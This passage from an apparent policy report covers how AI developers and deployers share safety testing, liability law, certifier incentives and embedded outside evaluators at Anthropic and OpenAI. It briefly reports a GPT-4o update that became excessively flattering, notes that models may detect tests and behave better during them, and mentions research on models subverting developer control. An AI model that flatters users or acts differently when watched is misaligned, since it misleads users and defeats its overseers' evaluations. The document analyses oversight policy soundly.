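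The card scheme also produces instructions specific enough for an evaluator to check one by one. Meta's advice that downstream firms should tailor testing to their applications is too general to check this way. More useful documentation might specify which safety results depend on Llama Guard, how they change with a document search attached, and which settings Meta never tried. The deployer could then focus on what Meta's tests didn't cover.

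A deployer that downloads a model can easily check that it is the right one. The deployer can calculate the file's hash, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anything in the file has changed, and compare it with the one the developer published. This is AI's closest equivalent to the drug maker's identity test. It takes almost no effort and is particularly useful when the file comes from a third party. To deal with long supply chains for medicines, a report by the World Health Organization and the UN's drugs office recommends, according to RAPS, that manufacturers buy high-risk ingredients from approved vendors acting for the original maker.

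Customers of a hosted model have no model file to check, so they must trust the version label. But they can ask the same questions at intervals and compare the results. Suppose a model refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests in January and 170 of 200 in June. If the two rounds are independent samples, that fall of ten percentage points is more than three times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), so something has probably changed. A fall from 190 to 186 is smaller than one standard error and could easily be chance. A test of this size can detect a major change in the model but is too small to confirm a developer's claim that failures are rare.

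The supplier's terms of service may prevent even this check. Such terms kept commercial models out of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark. Deployers can't reasonably be expected to verify a developer's safety results if they are forbidden to ask the model the kind of questions that produced those results. Developers could give business customers a supervised way to run such tests.

### When a change calls for another test

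Further training may change a model's behaviour in areas it wasn't meant to affect, so AI developers can't easily isolate its effects. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests that governed the release measured flattery, so a firm that used ChatGPT to advise its staff could have read all the favourable results and missed the problem.

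A deployer should therefore treat any new version of the model as a material change until a test suggests otherwise. It could run its fixed set of questions first, look closely at whatever changed, and repeat the more expensive tests only where a mistake would do serious harm. The deployer's own changes need the same attention. Correcting the opening hours in a shop's documents is unlikely to matter, but adding a tool that issues refunds calls for new tests even if the model is the same.

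Some evidence goes out of date without any change to the product. A model's resistance to hostile prompts, like a chip's resistance to attack, depends partly on what attackers have learned. The 18-month limit for chip reports would probably be too long for AI, because people can try a new way around the safeguards the same day someone publishes it. A developer could put an expiry date on its red-teaming results, or at least tell deployers when a new attack has made those results unreliable.

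### Why a model is not like paint

Reusing test results works well for lead because lead content is a property of the material. If every part of a toy is below the limit before assembly, and nothing adds lead afterwards, every part of the finished toy is below the limit too. An AI application can be unsafe even when its model and documents are each safe on their own, so approving them separately isn't enough.

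Even the test for loose parts is simpler than an application test. It has a fixed procedure and a legal definition of failure, and each copy of the toy should perform much like the last. An AI model may answer the same question differently the second time, and two deployers may disagree about whether an answer is acceptable. Models can also sometimes detect a test and behave better during it, whereas testing a toy doesn't change the amount of lead in its paint.

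These differences make the drug rule a better guide than the toy rule for most AI safety results. A drug maker can rely on a supplier's analysis as long as it periodically compares some of the supplier's results with its own and they agree. A deployer could treat a developer's refusal rates the same way, by testing a sample from its own application and then testing more if its refusal rate differs from the developer's.

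## How duties on one party change the effort of the other

A deployer that checks a sample of the developer's refusal rates still depends on the developer to have tested carefully. How carefully the developer tests depends partly on what the law requires of deployers. If every deployer must make its product meet a certain standard, the developer may leave more of the work to them. Liability also affects effort, because a firm that won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it.

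### A game between two firms

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study how rules for one firm affect the other. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine. The two firms share the revenue. In the simplest version a single number measures safety, and events happen in this order:

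1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer raises safety from zero to β<sub>0</sub>.
4. The specialist raises it further, to β<sub>1</sub>.

Either firm can withdraw, in which case both get nothing. Otherwise their payoffs are:

U<sub>G</sub> = δrβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>

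U<sub>D</sub> = (1 − δ)rβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

U<sub>G</sub> is the developer's payoff and U<sub>D</sub> is the specialist's. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and the developer gets a share δ of it. The constants c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> set how expensive safety is for each firm. The model squares the improvements when calculating cost, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost.

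Suppose that c<sub>0</sub>, c<sub>1</sub> and r all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The specialist earns 0.5 for each extra unit of safety. Its marginal cost is 2(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>), which reaches 0.5 when it has added 0.25, so the specialist stops there regardless of how much the developer invested. The developer can predict this, and the same calculation leads it to invest 0.25 too. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm gets 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25<sup>2</sup> = 0.1875.

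Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.40 for the specialist alone, which is below the product's current level. The developer can now invest nothing, knowing the specialist will have to reach 0.40 by itself. The developer gets 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, slightly more than before. The specialist pays for all the safety and gets 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.40<sup>2</sup> = 0.04, which is still better than withdrawing. The rule has reduced safety from 0.50 to 0.40.

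Without the floor, a developer that invested nothing would get a product at 0.25 and a payoff of 0.125. The floor guarantees it a better product, at the specialist's expense.

Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows of this table, and the others follow from their formulas.

| Floor | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
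| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a floor on the specialist alone reduces safety if it lies between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower floor changes nothing. A higher floor increases safety, though the developer then invests only enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing. At a floor of 1, the specialist makes no profit, so any cost the model leaves out would drive the specialist from the market.

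### Why both firms can gain from stricter rules

If a regulator requires the developer to invest at least 0.5 and the specialist at least 1, safety doubles and each firm's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could have invested these amounts without a regulator, but neither could have trusted the other to do so.

If the developer and the specialist promised each other to invest 0.5 each, the specialist would do better to invest only 0.25 once the developer had done its part. The specialist would end up with 0.3125 instead of 0.25, and the developer with 0.125, less than if it had never made the promise. Each firm pays for its own work but shares the resulting revenue, so each would like the other to do more. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device because it makes the promises binding, and they suggest this could help explain why some firms ask for regulation. A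 private contract could do the same if both firms could measure safety and prove a breach in court, but AI firms often can't agree on what a safe answer is.

### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that a safety floor on the specialist alone can make the product less safe. A floor with this effect, below the unregulated safety level, exists in every game where safety is one number, costs are quadratic, revenue is positive and both firms receive some of it. They expect the proof to work for costs that rise with higher powers too. A second theorem shows that both firms gain if the regulator sets the developer's floor slightly above the level the developer would have chosen and raises the specialist's by twice as much. A legislator cannot tell from either theorem whether a particular law falls into the harmful range.

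The size of the effect depends on whether the firms can renegotiate their revenue split. In Laufer and colleagues' own example of backfiring, the firms choose the split after learning the rule, to maximise their combined payoff. A floor of 0.49 then reduces safety by only 0.01. By the same formulas, firms facing a floor of 0.40 would give the developer about 40% of the revenue. The developer would then rather keep investing, and safety would stay at 0.50. Safety would fall to 0.40 only if the firms couldn't change the split.

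Real products also need to perform well, so Laufer and colleagues added performance as a second attribute. They solved 49,686 versions of this game with different floors and revenue splits, and again found that the specialist's floor backfired when it was set just below the unregulated safety level.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a minimum safety requirement does not backfire in a model with one developer and several competing downstream firms. Each firm adds safety data until it reaches its own target. A requirement below that target changes nothing, while a higher one makes the firms invest more without reducing the developer's investment. Laufer and colleagues did find backfiring, which Tsoy attributes to their simplified costs and to their not modelling downstream competition and bargaining directly.

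Backfiring also seems to depend on when the firms bargain. In the game with backfiring, the firms settle the split before anyone invests, so the developer can leave work to the specialist without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's game, they negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, so a developer that leaves its customers more to do earns less from them. If the two firms in the earlier example bargained over a flat fee after the developer had invested, backfiring would disappear there too, even with quadratic costs. A small clinic that pays a published price is probably closer to the first game, while a large bank that negotiates its own contract is probably closer to the second.

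The developer in Tsoy's analysis may still invest too little, because it collects only part of the benefit its customers receive. Shared tests are underfunded for the same reason. Suppose the developer captures half of the benefit and needs four times as much data to double it. While its customers are still adding their own data, the developer will use about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

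Both models assume that safer products earn more, either through higher revenue or through fewer costly accidents. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, point out that consumers can't easily judge the quality of AI products or predict how often the products will produce made-up facts. Some sellers also exaggerate. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and falsely claimed it could replace human expertise. In Laufer and colleagues' example, unregulated safety is half of r, so it would fall from 0.50 to 0.05 if buyers rewarded safety only a tenth as much. That would strengthen the argument for a rule, though a weak rule could still backfire.

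### From safety investment to testing

Both models are about spending on safety and assume that a regulator can see perfectly how safe a product is. In practice, a regulator would need tests to find out, so applying the models to testing is an inference. Neither paper includes a real case of a rule backfiring.

The inference that a duty on one party reduces the other's effort is strongest for tests that either could run, such as ordinary safety questions. If the law required each deployer to ask a few hundred such questions, a developer might reasonably drop its own set and let customers report the faults. Developer and deployers could then all miss faults too rare to show up in a few hundred questions.

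The game applies less well to tests that only one party can run. In the game, the developer cuts back because the specialist will make up the difference. A hospital can't make up for a missing weapons test, however strict its own duty is. Requiring hospitals to test therefore gives the developer no reason either to drop the weapons test or to run it.

A duty on the developer could also make deployers less careful. In Tsoy's economic model, downstream firms invest less in safety as the developer invests more, which does no harm there because one kind of safety data can replace the other. But a hospital that skips its local trial because the developer has tested the foundation model loses evidence of how it performs in that hospital, which the developer can't supply.

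### Placing the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply

The law can also make firms pay for harm instead of setting a minimum standard. In Tsoy's main model, only the downstream firms pay for accidents. Shifting part of those costs to the developer leaves safety and profits the same, because the developer raises its fees to cover what it expects to pay. This result holds only if the firms can bargain over both the fee and the downstream firm's safety work, understand the risk, and have enough money to pay. Otherwise, it matters whom the law holds liable.

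Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff's influential *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) proposes placing the loss on the party best able to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose a developer can correct a fault once for €200,000, while 1,000 deployers could each work around it for €1,000. Correcting it at the source saves €800,000, so the developer should bear the loss if it leaves the fault in place. But deployers can set refund limits more easily than the developer can, because each of 1,000 shops can set its own in an hour, while the developer would first have to learn the rules of all 1,000.

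*Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument about users' mistakes, since one design change can spare every user from having to be constantly careful. The post reaches the opposite conclusion about deliberate misuse, because a user can easily refrain from it, while a designer has to defeat someone who adapts to each new defence. This is a good reason to hold the misuser liable, though liability doesn't help much if the misuser has no money or has built a weapon.

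*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) applies similar reasoning to particular systems. If a country changes the layout of its licence plates, the developer of a plate-reading system should be liable for updating it. If a deployer adapts an open model to a special purpose, the deployer should be primarily liable for the new risks. The developer and deployer should both be liable for attacks that feed biased data into a system that learns from its users, because defending against them requires work on both the model and the product.

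Several economic studies favour holding developers liable more often. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports their findings that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that operators can do less to prevent it as a model becomes more autonomous or as the developer's knowledge advantage grows. If so, the developer of an agent that chooses its own tools should bear more of the burden than the developer of a fixed chart summariser.

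Holding only one party liable is risky when several could reduce the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party that doesn't face liability will tend to invest too little in doing so. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step can be held responsible for an error, but the designer of the faulty document search that caused it can't.

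Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) draws on the American treatment of medical products, which combines federal regulation with liability. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, Sharkey thinks the cheapest-cost-avoider test suits AI because courts would ask who was best placed to prevent the harm and wouldn't have to trace every answer through an opaque model. They would still need to estimate the cost of prevention, though, and the firms they are judging hold much of the evidence.

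### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It applies to products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December in the original text.

The directive counts software as a product. It counts anything built into or connected to a product as a component, including a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A model that a developer hosts and an application calls seems to fit this description. The rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that publishes a model's weights as part of its business can't safely assume it is exempt.

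Suppose a European hospital buys a chart summariser, and a patient is injured because the summary left out an allergy. The firm that made the summariser is liable if the product was defective. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the summariser defective. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either without working out each firm's share. The hospital is not a manufacturer if it only uses the tool, though it could be one if it had built the tool for its own use. Other national laws may still hold a hospital responsible even when it only uses the tool.

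The developer can escape liability by proving that the fault came from the summariser's design, such as a limit on how many notes it could read. The maker of the finished product is therefore likely to bear the loss if sound parts work badly together. That firm is usually also best placed to test the combination.

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into use, also becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. DataGuidance, a legal information service, explains that changes made through software updates or continuous learning count in the same way as physical ones.

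Further training may or may not meet this test. If a developer foresaw in its risk assessment that customers would train the model on school mathematics, that training might not be a substantial modification, even if it weakened the model's refusals. The firm that did the training could also defend itself by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product it hadn't affected. That is easy to prove for a car with new seats but harder for a retrained model, so the firm would probably need safety tests from before and after the training.

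Manufacturers normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if software, an update or the lack of a safety update caused the defect and was still under their control. A developer that changes a hosted model therefore can't defend itself by showing that the version it first sold was safe.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. A job applicant rejected by a biased system would have to rely on another law. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one such law, which Colorado passed in 2026. In certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions, the law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. Under a rule like this, a good record of testing could reduce a deployer's share of the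 fault.

### What a contract can move

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* notes that a contract between the upstream and downstream developer can affect which of them bears the risk of liability. Two common methods are an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other party's losses, and a cap on what one party can recover from the other.

Suppose the maker of a medical application pays a developer €20,000 a year for a model, under a contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. A fault in the model causes the application to injure a patient, and the maker pays €500,000 in compensation. If the cap is valid, the maker can recover at most €20,000, or 4% of its loss, from the developer, which could have corrected the fault. The developer therefore has little reason to pay for a test that would have found the fault.

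The European Union directive limits such arrangements by barring any contract from reducing what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The patient could still claim the full €500,000 from the developer, despite the cap. Under national law, a firm that has paid a victim can seek repayment from others who are liable. The directive explicitly removes this right if the firm waived it in a contract with a software supplier that was a small or very small enterprise at the time. This protects a start-up selling a component to a large manufacturer, but the leading model developers are too large to benefit.

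When a business suffers the loss, recovery depends much more on its contract, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If a faulty model costs a bank money, the bank may recover only what its contract allows. Larger deployers can negotiate better terms, or at least ask for a lower price in return for bearing the risk. A small deployer may accept standard terms without knowing enough about the model to price the risk.

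### A traveller and a chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a claim against a deployer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline stated that it didn't accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the request.

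Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The British Columbia small claims tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

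Business Law Today cautions that the Air Canada decision did not come from a court. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have been built on a foundation model. One tribunal refused to treat a chatbot as separate from the company using it. No developer took part in the case, and the tribunal did not decide whether the company could recover anything from its supplier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a more direct test of a developer's responsibility, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*.

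### When the threat of a claim is too weak

An application test that compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's written policy could have caught the mistake. But liability encourages a firm to run such a test only if enough customers make claims. Suppose 1,000 travellers each lost C$650 and 2% of them claimed. The airline would pay C$13,000 for C$650,000 of harm. Most people won't bring a case over a few hundred dollars, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that people who turn to AI for legal help often do so because they lack the expertise and resources to bring a claim.

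The same paper discusses firms that can't pay for the harm they cause, which lawyers call judgment-proof. Suppose a start-up with €1 million in assets sells a product that has a 1% chance of causing €50 million of harm. The expected harm is €500,000, but the start-up can lose only its €1 million, so its expected loss is €10,000. It would save money by skipping a €15,000, 75-hour application test, even if the test would eliminate the risk. Making only the deployer liable therefore gives small firms with dangerous products too little financial reason to test.

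Insurance could help if insurers set conditions for coverage or charged less to firms that tested. According to Jotwell, Sharkey expects insurers to collect information about risks across the firms they cover. An insurer covering hundreds of hospitals might notice an error that each had seen only once, but it would need to know which hospitals used the same model.

Liability can also discourage firms from looking for faults or writing them down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and hide the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. A developer that feared lawsuits might therefore run fewer tests, or tell deployers less about the results.

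The EU's new rules partly remove this incentive, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it did not know of the defect. It can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but failure to test is no defence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer withholds it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts this.

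## Who should hire and pay the tester

Courts, deployers and patients would all like test results from someone with no stake in the product. But someone has to hire an outside tester, give it access and usually pay it, and each of these gives the client some influence over the results.

The developer wants to release its model. A delay gives rivals time to catch up, and a bad test result may help anyone who later sues it. A deployer still choosing a model has good reason to want the truth about each candidate. Once it has signed a contract, trained its staff and announced a launch date, it is in much the same position as the developer.

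A tester may be lenient because it wants the client to hire it again. If one client provides half of a testing firm's income, losing that client over a harsh report could threaten the firm's survival. A tester can also lean towards finding faults, for instance if it sells the repairs. Reputation limits both biases, but only if mistakes come to light. If a tool that summarises patient charts leaves out allergies, the omission will eventually embarrass whoever approved it. A tester that misses a model's dangerous ability may go undetected for years, until someone uses that ability.

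### When the developer pays

Who pays for a test can affect how well informed customers are, even if the tester never lies. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares a market where the seller can buy a test with one where the buyer can. In both, the tester sets a price for the test, and the seller learns the quality of its product and sets a price for it. The seller or the buyer, depending on the market, then decides whether to have the product tested. If it is tested, the tester publishes the true result. Finally, the buyer decides whether to buy the product.

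Suppose the seller is a developer and the buyer is a deployer. The deployer would pay €100,000 for a good model and €20,000 for a poor one. A good model costs the developer €50,000 to supply, and a poor one costs nothing. Three in ten developers have a good model. Each developer knows which kind it has, but the deployer doesn't.

Without a certifier, the deployer would pay at most the average value, 0.3 × 100,000 + 0.7 × 20,000 = €44,000. That wouldn't cover the cost of a good model, so only poor ones would sell. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the example of second-hand cars.

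Suppose a certifier can test a model at a cost of €10,000, and the developer decides whether to buy the test. A developer with a good model will pay up to €50,000, because a certified model sells for €100,000. A developer with a poor model won't pay anything, because the test would expose it. The deployer can therefore infer that any model without a certificate is poor, and offers €20,000 for it. This lets the deployer learn the quality of all 100 models in a group of 100 when the certifier tests only the 30 good ones.

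### When the deployer pays

If the deployer instead decides whether to test the model, it cannot infer anything about the model's quality from the lack of a test, because the developer did not choose to skip it. The deployer can judge quality only by the developer's asking price, and a developer with a poor model can ask for as much as one with a good model.

Under Stahl and Strausz's formulas, a developer with a good model asks €60,000. A developer with a poor model asks €60,000 three times in seven and €20,000 otherwise. If 30 of 100 models are good and 70 are poor, 30 of each are offered at €60,000, so a deployer who sees that price has an even chance of getting a good model. The deployer orders a test two times in three and doesn't buy if the test shows that the model is poor.

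Neither developers nor deployers can gain by changing their behaviour. Every developer would bluff if deployers never tested, but none would if deployers always tested, and the testing would then be a waste of money.

In this example, the certifier earns the most by charging €20,000. If it charged less, fewer developers would bluff, so deployers would be surer of what they were buying and have less reason to test. The test is most valuable when deployers' doubt is evenly balanced, so the certifier sets the price that keeps them that unsure, without misreporting any result.

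| Per 100 models | Developer pays | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a test | €50,000 | €20,000 |
| Models tested | 30 | 40 |
| Poor models sold at the higher price | 0 | 10 |
| Models left unsold | 0 | 20 |
| Certifier's profit | €1.2 million | €0.4 million |
| Total value, after costs | €2.6 million | €2.1 million |

Stahl and Strausz prove that total welfare and the certifier's profit are both higher when the developer pays, as long as the certifier charges at least enough to cover its costs. They point to car parts, where the supplier rather than the car maker requests about 80% of the tests.

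Subsidies can make it better for deployers to pay for testing than for developers to pay. If a government or charity covered nearly all of the €10,000, deployers would need to test only about 80% of the higher-priced models to stop developers bluffing. The certifier would test 24 models instead of 30, and the total value would rise to about €2.66 million. In this example, having deployers pay is better whenever their share is less than about €6,100 per test. Stahl and Strausz use this result to defend non-profit consumer organisations, such as Which? in the UK and Germany's Stiftung Warentest, which sell their results to the public.

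### What the comparison assumes

The economic model has one seller and one buyer, while a foundation model may have thousands of buyers. This probably strengthens the case for making the developer pay, because one certificate can serve all the buyers, whereas deployers would each wait for someone else to order the test.

In the model, quality also means the same thing to everyone. This assumption suits tests of whether a foundation model can help someone build weapons or how often it invents facts. It suits tests of a specific application much less, since a chart summary that satisfies an emergency physician may not satisfy a family doctor.

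Buyers pay only for what they care about. A hospital won't pay more for a chart summariser whose model can't help terrorists, so neither the hospital nor the developer gains much from buying a certificate that proves this. Tests for dangers to third parties therefore need a law that requires them, public money to fund them, or a developer that is worried about its reputation.

Stahl and Strausz study voluntary certification. If the law instead requires every developer to buy a test, buying one reveals nothing, and deployers learn only from the results. Even when testing is voluntary, a missing certificate is informative only if good developers would normally have one. An AI developer may have gone without an outside evaluation because its model was bad, it feared leaks, or no qualified tester was available.

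Deployers may also learn almost nothing from a certificate. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in a 1999 article that a monopoly certifier that is free to choose what it discloses may earn most by disclosing almost nothing. Suppose models are worth anything from zero to €100,000, with every value equally likely, and the certifier gives the same badge to any developer that pays. Deployers will pay €50,000, the average value, for a model with the badge, and will assume that a model without it is worth nothing. Nearly every developer, even one whose model is worth €90,000, will therefore pay close to €50,000 for the badge, and deployers will learn nothing from it.

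Stahl and Strausz reach a different result partly because good products in their market can't sell without a certificate. In Lizzeri's market, every product would sell anyway, and certification only moves money from sellers to the certifier. Lizzeri's certifier also has to charge the same fee whatever the result. If it could charge more for a better certificate, full disclosure would be at least as profitable as revealing less. His result is a reason to give little weight to a statement that outsiders have evaluated an AI model unless the statement includes their findings.

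Both models assume that the certifier tells the truth. Stahl and Strausz find this reasonable for car parts, because a part that fails on the road exposes a dishonest test. They are more cautious about credit ratings. Rating agencies originally charged investors, switched to charging the companies they rated in the 1970s, and faced calls to switch back after the 2008 financial crisis. Stahl and Strausz say a switch would make sense only if the agencies' bias is significantly worse when the rated company pays, which they can't determine from their theory.

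### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the tested firm pays the tester comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013), a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required its more polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

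The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants for two years. They chose 233 of the plants at random for a new system. The regulator's programme assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could neither choose nor reward its auditor. Engineers returned unannounced to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

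Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the auditors' reported readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. The plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs most. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants that couldn't choose them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

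The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A central pool without repeat measurements might have produced fair but careless audits. The regulator could also punish plants that exceeded the limits, which gave them a reason to clean up once the audits became accurate.

### Competition between testers

Evidence from car inspections in New York State suggests that competition does not drive out bad testers, although Lizzeri found that competing certifiers can end up revealing everything. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013), studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

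The study was observational, and garages in busy areas may differ in other ways. But the explanation is plausible because the state restricted what garages could charge. A garage couldn't simply cut its price to attract more customers, and leniency was one of the few other things it could offer.

In Lizzeri's model, a certificate's value depends only on what buyers conclude from it, so a certifier that approves everything has little to sell once a stricter one appears. New York car owners, however, need a pass, and the law treats every garage's pass the same. AI testing could resemble either market. Competition among testers may help if deployers can compare them and ignore the weak ones. But if a law accepts a pass from any approved tester, developers will have the same reason as car owners to look for a lenient one.

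### Evaluators inside AI companies

The leading AI developers have recently begun to let outside testers work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

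According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own scope: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its conditions in the most detail.

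| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | For six weeks: a handful of models, their full written reasoning, selected evaluations and past transcripts |
| Payment | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | No fee; OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
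| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but considers Altman's promise unmet. Transluce can ask for more access, though OpenAI may refuse, and it will publish what it asked for and what it got. The two organizations plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

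The restriction on internal models matters because a developer may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. Transluce will examine at least one such model. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The public will see only the findings on released models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's control. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't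 demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

A right to redact confidential information can still lead to extensive redactions, as it did in METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic. METR had at least kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it. Without that right, readers might have thought the published evidence was complete. Transluce and Apollo negotiated similar rights, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators.

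### Money and access

A tester that takes no fee from a developer still depends on it. OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether Transluce gets the access it requests. An evaluation group's research, reputation and donations may depend on continued access to the leading models. A developer could withdraw that access from a critical evaluator, much as a Gujarat factory could drop a strict auditor. It would at least have to do so openly, since both companies have publicly named their evaluators.

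Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR, and adds that it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

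He is right about the authority. Unlike a bank examiner, METR can't stay if the company wants it to leave. But the record so far doesn't suggest that METR goes easy on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and in October it was similarly critical of another. In both cases it agreed with the company that the risk was low, and nobody yet knows whether the arrangement would survive if METR found that Anthropic should stop a release. METR also works with both companies, so it depends less on either than a tester with a single client would.

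Anthropic has a more conventional commercial relationship with Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will fund the work directly, while saying that pooled or government money would be better but that neither is available yet.

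Accenture is also the largest deployer of Anthropic's Claude Code, so it has good reason to want faults found and corrected. But it also helps other businesses adopt AI, and an alarming report on Claude could hurt its sales. A rule against testers holding equity in the developer would not cover this conflict.

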